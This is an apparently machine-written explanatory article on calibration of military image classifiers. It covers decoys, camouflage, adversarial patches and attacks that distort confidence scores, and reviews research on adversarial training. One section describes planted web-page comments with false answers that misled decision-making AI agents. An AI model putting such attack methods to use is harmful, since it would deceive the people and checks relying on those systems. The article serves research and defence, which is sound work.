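# Confident errors by military image classifiers facing decoys, camouflage and adversarial perturbations

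## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of deception

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. In military use, the picture may come from a drone, a satellite or a weapon sight, and the labels may range from "tank" and "truck" to "civilian bus". The classifier also outputs its confidence in the label, a number between 0 and 1. People and other software act on that number. A high value may put an object straight onto a target list, while a low one may send the picture to an analyst. This makes sense only if the confidence matches how often the label is right. Researchers call that match calibration and usually measure it on benign data, meaning test pictures that no adversary has chosen or altered.

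In war, image classifiers have to deal with deliberate deception. Armies draped nets over vehicles and set out dummies long before neural networks existed, and since the 2010s researchers have learned to compute patterns that make a particular network err. Some of these methods produce a wrong label with high confidence, while others prevent the classifier from producing any label, which leaves no confidence score to inspect.

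### How a network arrives at a confidence

The final layer of a classifier puts out one raw score, or logit, for each label on the list. Logits can be of any size and can be negative. A function called softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and $K$ is the number of labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual convention of taking the label with the largest share as the network's answer and the size of that share as its confidence. Suppose the logits for tank, truck and bus are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the network's answer is "tank", with confidence 54.6/64.7, or about 0.84.

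Softmax only compares the listed labels with one another, so it doesn't measure how familiar the image is. The probabilities add up to 1 for any image. If the list has no label for a plywood copy of a tank, softmax still divides all the probability among tanks, trucks and buses.

A battlefield picture often holds several objects, so many systems use a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Detectors can produce up to hundreds of boxes per image, and standard designs give each one a class confidence, according to *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026). Some designs also estimate whether the box holds an object rather than background, and multiply this objectness score by the class score to get the final confidence. The detector then discards any box whose confidence is below a cut-off. Evaluations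 commonly fix the cut-off at 0.3 or 0.5, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, cites best values between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the detector and the data.

An object that gets no box above the cut-off is a missed detection, and as Lane points out, it has no confidence attached. Recalibration cannot help here either. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that a detector gives no probability that a region is empty, so there is no number to correct.

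### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Of 100 labels that a calibrated network reports with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The probability $P$ is defined over a population, which for Guo and colleagues is the joint distribution of pictures and true labels. Calibration therefore depends on both the network and the supply of pictures, and the same network may lose it if the supply changes. Guo and colleagues' methods for improving calibration explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution.

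No finite test can check the equation at every $c$. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number. Here is an invented test on 100 pictures of vehicles, with three bins:

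| Confidence range | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.92 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.085. If an adversary adds five decoys and the network classifies each as a tank with confidence 0.95, the top bin grows to 55 pictures, with 40 still classified correctly. Its accuracy drops to 0.73 and the ECE rises to about 0.126, although the network hasn't changed. Even the higher ECE understates the error on the decoys, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95, because it averages them with the hundred ordinary pictures.

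Lane notes that averaging can also hide errors within a bin, where overconfidence on one group of pictures can cancel underconfidence on another. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.12 in the table.

The Brier score does not use bins. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that counts each prediction as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then takes the mean squared difference between that value and the confidence. A wrong label at 0.95 confidence has a squared error of 0.90, while one at 0.40 has a squared error of 0.16. The score combines calibration with refinement, which is roughly how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE leaves out refinement. Lane gives the example of a classifier that always answers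 50% on data split evenly between two classes. It is well calibrated overall but of little use.

Temperature scaling is the simplest common repair for bad calibration. Engineers divide every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, which they fit on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Guo and colleagues used the method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The order of the logits stays the same, so the label and the accuracy don't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes. When a network has been deceived, temperature scaling can therefore at most lower its confidence in the wrong label, using a $T$ that engineers fitted to other pictures.

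The 2017 finding that modern networks are poorly calibrated is now partly out of date. Lane cites later work which found that a network's structure affected calibration more than its size did, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks), were among the best calibrated.

Calibration has to be measured differently for detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box enough, often if the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Precision, the fraction of reported boxes that are correct, then replaces accuracy, so objects without a box aren't counted. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) reports experiments that varied the confidence cut-off from 0 to 1 on four detectors. The detection version of ECE was best at a cut-off near 1, where only a few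 very confident boxes remain and every other object is missed. By the same logic, a camouflage net that removes a tank from a detector's output can leave the measured calibration as good as before, or better. Good calibration is worth having, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* concedes, but it doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate.

Detectors can fail in this way even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another. At the chosen cut-off, most of its errors were missed objects.

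### What the adversary changes and has to know

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Testers make this strong assumption to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but may be able to submit images and see the system's outputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. For instance, they may know the architecture but not the parameters.

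Most of the older military craft needs no knowledge of a model at all.

| Means | What it changes | What the adversary must know |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The set of objects present | What the real object looks like to the enemy's sensors |
| Camouflage | The look of a real object | What the sensors pick up, and what the background looks like to them |
| Adversarial perturbation | The pixels of an image | The model, its answers to queries, or a similar model |
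| Adversarial patch | The pixels in one area, often by way of a print in the scene | As for a perturbation, plus how the print will look to the camera |

Finabel (2025), the European army interoperability centre, quotes the American joint definition of a decoy as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon, meant to deceive surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation. Building a decoy requires knowledge of the signatures it must imitate. Knight (2024), in *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military*, describes a January 2023 project in which student teams worked with the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division on portable copies of the Bradley fighting vehicle. The teams addressed the appearance, heat and radio emissions by which an enemy recognises a Bradley. *JP 3-13.4*, the American joint doctrine on military deception, likewise calls for planners to have current intelligence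 on how the adversary sees the battlefield.

Camouflage starts from a real object. The Department of the Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010), a manual the Army has since replaced, lists hiding, blending, disguising and disrupting an object's appearance alongside decoying. It tells small-unit leaders to judge their own positions from the enemy's viewpoint, if possible through night-vision or thermal devices and in aerial images. This tests camouflage against sensors and the people who read them. A camouflage net that passes was not designed to fool a neural network, and may or may not do so.

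An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is designed to fool a model. The attacker computes a change to the input that alters the network's output, and the altered picture may look the same to a person as the original. If the change covers the whole image, the attacker needs access to the image data between the camera and the network, which an enemy in the field will seldom have. A patch avoids this problem because it concentrates the change in one region, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes, and anyone can print it and carry it into the scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) presents a patch designed to work across many backgrounds, positions and angles. The categories can overlap, since a net printed with a computed pattern is both camouflage and a patch.

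### Four results of deception

Suppose a system acts on any label with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and it is shown a tank that someone has tried to disguise. If it outputs "truck" at 0.95, it has made a confident error. If it outputs "truck" at 0.45, it has made a hesitant error. If it detects nothing, that is a missed detection. If it outputs "tank", the disguise has failed to change the label. For a decoy tank, "tank" at 0.95 is a confident error, and detecting nothing is a correct result.

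Brown and colleagues showed that a printed sticker can cause an image classifier to make a confident error. The network VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these outcomes, and the difference matters a great deal when a system passes doubtful cases to a person. Guo and colleagues recommend this arrangement for medicine, with a doctor taking over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, and Emde and colleagues describe the same use. Three opponents might each make such a system fail on 20 vehicles out of 100. If all 20 failures are hesitant errors, an analyst sees every one and may correct it. If they are confident errors, the analyst sees none and the system acts on all 20. If they are missed detections, the analyst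 again sees none, and no record shows that the vehicles were there.

Having a person review the confident cases as well would help less than expected. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites studies in which people relied more on a system's advice when its confidence was high, and in which a few confident mistakes were enough to damage their trust and performance. An attacker can also cause harm without changing the label, by raising or lowering the confidence. Large numbers of correct labels at 0.5 confidence would give analysts more work than they could handle.

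Handing low-confidence images to a person protects against deception only to the extent that deceptive images tend to receive low confidence. A small expected calibration error (ECE) on benign data is evidence about images like those in the test, and an adversary has every reason to supply different ones. But the same network scores both, and whatever keeps its confidence low on unusual benign images might also keep it low on some decoys, camouflage nets or adversarial patches. Researchers dispute whether calibration on benign data predicts how confident a network will be when an enemy is trying to fool it.

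## The view that calibration on benign data says nothing about an adversary

Calibration depends on the distribution of images as well as on the network, so a test on benign data measures the expected calibration error (ECE) for that distribution only. An enemy who sets out decoys or alters images changes the distribution, and the definition of ECE implies no relation between the values before and after the change.

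An enemy can exploit even a well-calibrated classifier. One in twenty of the labels it reports at 0.95 confidence is wrong. Suppose one of those errors is a dummy vehicle seen from above, and the enemy can build more of them. A hundred copies will then produce about a hundred wrong labels at 0.95 confidence, so the calibration error on those copies is about 0.95. The benign test accurately measured how often confident errors occur by chance, but an enemy who finds just one can repeat it deliberately.

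People who hold this view conclude that a benign ECE of 1% and one of 10% are equally uninformative about deception.

### What a few deceptive inputs do to one bin

Take a bin of predictions with confidence $c$, and suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated there on benign data, so that its accuracy is also $c$. Now let a share $s$ of the inputs in the bin be deceptive, and let the classifier be right on a fraction $a$ of those. The accuracy of the bin becomes

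$$(1-s)\,c + s\,a$$

and the gap between confidence and accuracy is

$$c - \left[(1-s)\,c + s\,a\right] = s\,(c-a).$$

The benign test supplies only $c$. The other two quantities depend on how much deception the enemy attempts and how well it works.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures (1%) are deceptive, and all 100 land in the 0.95 bin with wrong labels. The bin also holds 495 (5%) of the 9,900 benign pictures, and the classifier labels about 470 of these correctly. The bin's accuracy is therefore 470 out of 595, or 79%, which is 16 points below the reported 0.95.

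This gap adds little to the overall ECE, because the bin holds only 5.95% of all pictures, and 5.95% of 16 points is just under one point. If $d$ is the fraction of all inputs that are deceptive, their contribution to ECE is always $d(c-a)$, however many benign pictures share the bin. The gap inside the bin, however, shrinks as the number of benign pictures in it grows. Had the bin held half of the benign pictures instead of 5%, the same 100 deceptions would have produced a gap of less than 2 points. The same number of deceptions at 0.95 therefore produces a larger gap in that bin for a cautious classifier that seldom reports 0.95 on benign pictures.

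Deception can also make calibration look better. Suppose the classifier is slightly underconfident, with 99% accuracy on benign pictures in its 0.95 confidence bin. If deceptive pictures make up 4% of the bin and all of them fool the classifier, accuracy falls to about 95% and the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

### Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label alone

The bin formula assumes that the enemy produces wrong labels. Some researchers have instead attacked only the confidence scores. If accuracy stays fixed, any change in calibration must come from the scores. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes a threat model in which the attacker wants to mislead the software or human operator that uses the uncertainty estimate, and doesn't care whether the label is right. In its experiments, such attacks distorted the estimates more than attacks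 that also tried to cause misclassification.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, described an early, simple attack. For each picture, the attacker finds a nudge to the pixels that raises the network's confidence in its current label. The attacker applies this nudge if the label is wrong, or the opposite nudge, which lowers confidence, if the label is right. If the nudge changes the label, the attacker halves it and tries again, leaving the picture unchanged after 15 failures.

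In one of their demonstrations, the network EfficientNet correctly labelled a photograph of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a photograph of binoculars as "tank" with low confidence. After the attack altered both photographs, the network was more confident about the binoculars than about the tank.

The full test used the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker had complete knowledge of the network and changed the pictures by little more than one step on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale. The attack left accuracy at 77.67%, but almost all of the 20% of predictions in which the network was most confident were wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv also averaged the error rate as a user accepts more and more predictions, starting with the most confident, and found that the attack raised this average from 0.069 to 0.553. The worst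 possible ordering, with every error ranked above every correct answer, would give about 0.558. An operator who responded by raising the confidence threshold would keep mostly wrong predictions.

The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the target, but it still did a lot of harm. In the black-box version, the attacker computed the changes on ten ResNet-50 networks and got only labels from the target. EfficientNet's average error rate rose to 0.185 with the same limit on the changes, and to 0.301 with a limit ten times larger. Averaging several networks helped against small changes but not much against larger ones. Under a white-box attack with a limit of 0.0005 on a 0-to-1 colour scale, a group of ten ResNet-50 networks had an average error rate of 0.134, compared with 0.269 for a single one. With a limit of 0.005, the rates were 0.511 for the group and 0.555 for the single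 network.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured mainly how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Emde and colleagues extended the method to calibration error itself, with four settings that raise or lower confidence in either the true label or the predicted one. The unattacked ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 3.70% on ImageNet, using bins with equal numbers of pictures. Changes of at most 2 steps out of 255 had these effects, with every label left as it was:

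| What the attack does | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Lowers confidence in the true label | 47.23% |
| Lowers confidence in the predicted label | 25.17% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 23.72% |
| Raises confidence in the true label | 1.06% |

The first setting does the most harm because it works in both directions. Where the network is right, its confidence falls. Where it is wrong, taking probability away from the true label leaves more for the wrong one. The third setting makes the network surer of everything. Galil and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 was right on 76% of the same validation set, and a network of that accuracy that was certain of every answer would be off by 24 points, almost exactly the figure in the table. The last setting helps the network, at least at this strength. One network with one accuracy, shown pictures that differ by amounts few people would notice, thus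 had calibration errors from 1% to 47%. (Emde and colleagues found smaller shifts in networks trained to resist attacks.)

### How far the error can go, and which part of it matters

Obadinma and colleagues describe four attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. An underconfidence attack lowers every confidence score, and an overconfidence attack raises them all. A maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence in wrong labels and lowers it in right ones. A random confidence attack picks a random target score for each image, which produces less extreme scores that carry little information.

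They also prove a ceiling for the third attack. Let $q$ be the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. At worst, the wrong labels, a share $1-q$ of the total, have confidence 1 and are each off by 1. The right labels, a share $q$, can't fall below a confidence of $1/K$, because with anything less the label would no longer be the largest share. Each is then off by $1 - 1/K$. Adding the two parts gives

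$$(1-q) + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

For a network with 88% accuracy on 100 classes, the highest possible expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.99. The attacks stopped well short of that because the researchers limited the number of attempts. The ECE values here are for black-box attacks on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design without convolutions. Besides CIFAR-100, the tests used Caltech-101 (object photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

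| Network and data | Accuracy | Before attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
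| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

Most of the large error in the "maximum" column comes from correct answers given with reduced confidence, which would overwhelm analysts with doubtful cases but would not cause a bus to be listed as a target. Overconfidence attacks are closer to the problem of confident errors, and they barely change the ECE, lowering it in four of the six rows.

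This reflects how ECE works more than how safe the networks are. An attack that keeps every label can't create new errors, so an accurate network has few errors to make confident. But on CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack raised ResNet-50's average confidence to 0.996, so at most 2% of the labels can have had confidence below 0.8. About 12% of the labels were wrong, so at least five-sixths of the errors would have passed a threshold of 0.8, even though the ECE was only 0.124.

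The attacker also needed more queries to raise confidence than to lower it. For CIFAR-100 images that ResNet-50 labelled with about 90% confidence, lowering confidence by 10 percentage points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by 10 took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

Improving a network's calibration on benign data does not necessarily help it under attack. Obadinma and colleagues applied several methods to ResNet-50 and repeated the maximum miscalibration attack. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the benign ECE to 0.034, but the attack raised it to 0.643, slightly worse than the unmodified network's 0.606 under the same attack. Fitting smooth curves (splines) to the scores gave the lowest benign ECE, 0.020, but the highest after the attack, 0.681. Two training methods meant to improve calibration or generalisation ended at about 0.60 and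 0.61.

The pattern is not uniform. On Caltech-101, the splines kept the error under attack to 0.104, against 0.347 for temperature scaling. The methods that did well on CIFAR-100 were designed with attackers in mind. One, which distorts the scores that a querying attacker relies on, kept the ECE to 0.225. The other, compression scaling, kept it to 0.218. Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling on the assumption that an accurate classifier should be confident, so it raises low scores. This undoes much of an attack that mostly lowers scores, but it seems poorly suited to a system facing decoys, because it would also raise the scores of errors made with low confidence.

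### Evidence from newer models

Later work has found the same weakness in other kinds of model. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a ResNet-50 that still recognises a Samoyed dog in an altered photograph, but with limited confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies calibration attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and notes that calibration methods in that field assume unperturbed data. Results are more mixed for language models that state their confidence in words. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks raised the ECE of GPT-4 in most cases but sometimes seemed to lower that of Llama-3 70B, probably because they reduced the confidence of a model that had been overconfident.

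Ordinary attacks that change the label can also make a classifier more confident on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran 201 evaluations of image classifiers. On clean pictures, plain softmax confidence was better at picking out errors than the more elaborate score they were studying, in every family of models. They then applied projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that increases the network's loss, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen clean picture would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. For softmax confidence it was 0.37, compared with 0.5 for chance, so the attacked pictures tended to have the higher confidence. A likely reason is that the loss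 keeps rising after the label flips, as the wrong label gains probability, so the attack continues to raise confidence in that label within the perturbation limit.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found something similar in CLIP, a model that labels pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Attacks limited to a single colour step often made CLIP more certain, although researchers generally expect a model to become less certain as pictures get harder or stranger. The same attacks cut its average accuracy over 16 datasets from 64% to about 4% or less, and its accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 43% to almost zero.

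The most direct recent test of the distribution argument doesn't involve images. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, examined four current models that choose an action quickly and report a confidence with it. One family, Jev, comes out of training aimed specifically at making confidence match outcomes. The task was to click the right button on a web page, for instance to say whether one number on the page was larger than another. The attacker could only write a comment on the page. In one version the comment gave a false answer and called it verified, and in the other it gave a false meaning for the numbers. These were the ECE values over 1,440 tasks:

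| Model | Clean pages | False answer | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 2.16% | 47.15% | 41.10% |
| Jev 1.14 | 1.72% | 6.90% | 52.82% |
| Luna Decisions | 3.38% | 45.70% | 11.75% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.25% | 46.89% | 38.61% |

Jev 1.14 was the best calibrated model on clean pages, and under attack it had both the lowest and the highest error in the table. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but in this comparison calibration on clean pages did not predict even which model would hold up better under attack, because that depended on which deception the attacker used.

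The results also fit the bin formula. Every page in the attacked sets was deceptive, so $s = 1$ and the gap should be about $c - a$. When shown false answers, Jev 1.13 had an average confidence of 83.4% and an accuracy of 36.8%. The difference is 46.6 points, close to its measured ECE of 47.15%. If only 1% of pages had carried a false answer, the same failure would have added roughly half a point to the ECE. Li and colleagues also found that raising the confidence threshold was not a dependable remedy, because it rejected more decisions but could raise the error rate among those that remained. When a false answer turned one of Jev 1.13's correct choices into a wrong one, the wrong choice had a confidence of at least 0.8 in three out of four cases.

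A false comment on a web page resembles a decoy in that the attacker plants misleading evidence where the model will encounter it and needs no access to the model's workings. But a camera looking at plywood differs from a language model reading a sentence, so the comparison is better support for the argument's logic than for any numerical prediction about a battlefield.

### Worst cases and ordinary enemies

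The image attacks in this literature assume access that a vehicle crew under a drone doesn't have. Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker changes pixels after the camera has recorded them. Obadinma and colleagues' black-box attacker also submits altered copies of a picture and reads the confidence each time. Their maximum attack on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 took a median of about 42 queries per picture. A pattern that works in a file may also not survive printing, distance and weather. Attacks are weaker, too, when the attacker has to guess at the model. Underconfidence attacks computed on the vision transformer raised the ECE of ResNet-50 from 0.051 to between 0.10 and 0.20, while attacks aimed at ResNet-50 directly raised it to 0.54.

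Galil and El-Yaniv also concede that their attacker must know the true label of every image. That is less of an obstacle in war, since an army knows which of its own tanks are decoys, but it would still have to learn which of them the enemy's network already misclassifies.

The worked example with the 0.95 bin is also a worst case, because it assumes that every deception succeeds and produces a high-confidence error. Real decoys and camouflage nets may often produce low-confidence errors, which would make $s$ in the top bin small.

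The argument shows that good calibration on benign data guarantees nothing about how a network will behave against an adversary. The claim that it provides no information is stronger. Supporting that claim would require comparing well-calibrated and badly calibrated networks against the deceptions armies actually use, and finding no difference. Attacks that can alter pixels freely are poorly suited to this comparison, because they can damage any ordinary network so severely that differences that matter against a weaker enemy may disappear.

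## The view that calibration and robustness are linked

A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. A picture close to a boundary is easy to attack because a small change can move it across. The classifier should also be less confident about such a picture, since almost identical pictures get a different label. A classifier that reports high confidence about pictures near a boundary is both badly calibrated and easy to fool. Some researchers therefore think that the two weaknesses share a cause and that engineers can fix them together. If they are right, a calibration test on benign data gives at least some information about how a classifier will behave against an adversary.

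### Easily attacked pictures

Qin, Wang and colleagues tested this idea on ordinary networks in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2021). For each test picture, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label. They sorted the pictures into ten equal groups by the size of that change, then measured accuracy, confidence and ECE on the unaltered pictures in each group. The networks were 91.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet.

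Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally larger for pictures that were easier to attack. ECE was close to zero for the pictures that were hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked pictures were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set reduced overfitting.

They then used the pattern to train better-calibrated networks. Their starting point was label smoothing, in which the training target for a picture of a tank might be 0.9 for "tank" instead of 1, with the rest shared among the other labels. Standard label smoothing treats every picture alike. Qin and colleagues instead set a separate target $t_r$ for each group $r$ of training pictures, again sorted by ease of attack. After each pass through the training data, they updated it using held-out pictures from the matching group:

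$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,[\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. A group with confidence above its accuracy gets a lower target, so the network learns to be less sure of pictures like those. The table gives the resulting ECE, including tests on pictures corrupted by noise, blur or weather. (The clean and corrupted columns come from different networks.)

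| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Standard label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Smoothing by ease of attack | 0.64% | 2.27% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of several ordinary networks | 0.90% | 2.21% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Knowing which pictures are easy to attack therefore helped to correct the network's confidence, even on kinds of damage that were absent from its training. This is good evidence that poor calibration and vulnerability to attack have a common cause. But a military buyer needs to reason in the reverse direction, inferring resistance to deception from good calibration, and these experiments don't test that inference. Fog and blur degrade a picture but aren't designed to produce a particular wrong label.

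### What adversarial training does to confidence

Adversarial training is designed to make a network's labels robust to attack, so any effect on its confidence is a by-product. At each training step, engineers alter images to mislead the network, then adjust it to label the altered images correctly.

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. They recorded average confidence separately for right and wrong labels, on clean pictures and under two attacks. The first was projected gradient descent, and many of the networks had been trained against some form of it. The second, Squares, makes random changes to a picture until the label flips.

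The ordinary networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, and under the projected gradient descent attack they were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, and their confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones under that attack. But on clean CIFAR pictures, the two kinds were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Against the Squares attack, the ordinary networks were almost as good at flagging attacked pictures and were sometimes more accurate. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training.

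The calibration figures from Grabinski and colleagues need caution. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, they report an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the averages are 0.68 and 0.27. An ordinary network that is confident throughout and right on more than nine clean pictures in ten cannot have an ECE of 0.67 in the usual sense. Qin and colleagues measured about 0.025 on the same data. The separate figures for confidence on right and wrong labels are better evidence. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated on clean data.

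Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer a mathematical reason for the lower confidence. Suppose there are two labels, and pictures of a certain kind show a tank with probability $p$. If the network assigns "tank" a probability $f$, ordinary training minimises the average penalty

$$-p\log f-(1-p)\log(1-f),$$

which is lowest at $f=p$, so the ideal network is calibrated. Now let an attacker reduce the probability of whichever label is correct by $\beta$. The penalty becomes

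$$-p\log(f-\beta)-(1-p)\log(1-f-\beta),$$

and its minimum moves to

$$f=p-\beta(2p-1).$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best confidence is 0.74. The network is underconfident on clean pictures because its learned confidence accounts for a possible attack. The proof assumes two classes, unlimited data and training that reaches a theoretical equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide to research.

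Their experiments mostly agree with it. They tested 23 adversarially trained networks with a signed version of ECE, in which positive values mean underconfidence and negative values mean overconfidence. On clean pictures, 21 of the 23 were underconfident. Ledda and colleagues then attacked the pictures to raise confidence as far as possible, by up to 8 colour steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Only nine networks ended up overconfident. (They consider the result for one of the nine unreliable, because its design can defeat the attack method without being truly robust.)

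The lower confidence can add to analysts' work. One CIFAR-10 network classified about 86% of clean pictures correctly but had a signed error of 0.39, which implies an average confidence of roughly 0.47. If a system acted only on labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would send a large share of this network's correct labels to an analyst.

Later work weakens the claim that adversarial training generally improves calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine quality measures and found that calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training. They also found that training on a larger image dataset improved calibration but made vision transformers easier to attack, so calibration and robustness can move in opposite directions.

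### Training a network to doubt attacked pictures

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct label on attacked images, up to a maximum change $\epsilon$. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that this confidence generalizes poorly to larger changes, because the training does not indicate which label is correct for them. An attacker can often succeed with a change only slightly larger than $\epsilon$.

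Their method teaches the network to lose confidence as the change grows. Half of each training batch is clean. In the other half, an attack looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong label. The training target for the attacked picture is a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all $K$ labels:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\cdot(\text{correct label})+(1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

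$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\rho$ controls how fast confidence should fall. With ten labels and $\rho=10$, a change one-tenth of the maximum, $\epsilon$, gives $\lambda=0.35$ and a target of 0.41 for the correct label. At half the maximum, the target is about 0.10, the same as for every other label. An even spread is also a sensible output for pictures changed by more than $\epsilon$, so nothing in the training target pushes the network to become confident again there.

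The system then rejects any picture with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures. For each type of change, they tested the method with seven attacks designed to maximise confidence in a wrong label, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. The network resisted larger changes and other types of change better than networks given standard adversarial training, even though it had trained on only one type. The other types included changes confined to a frame around the picture, which somewhat resemble a patch. The network also kept more of its accuracy on clean pictures.

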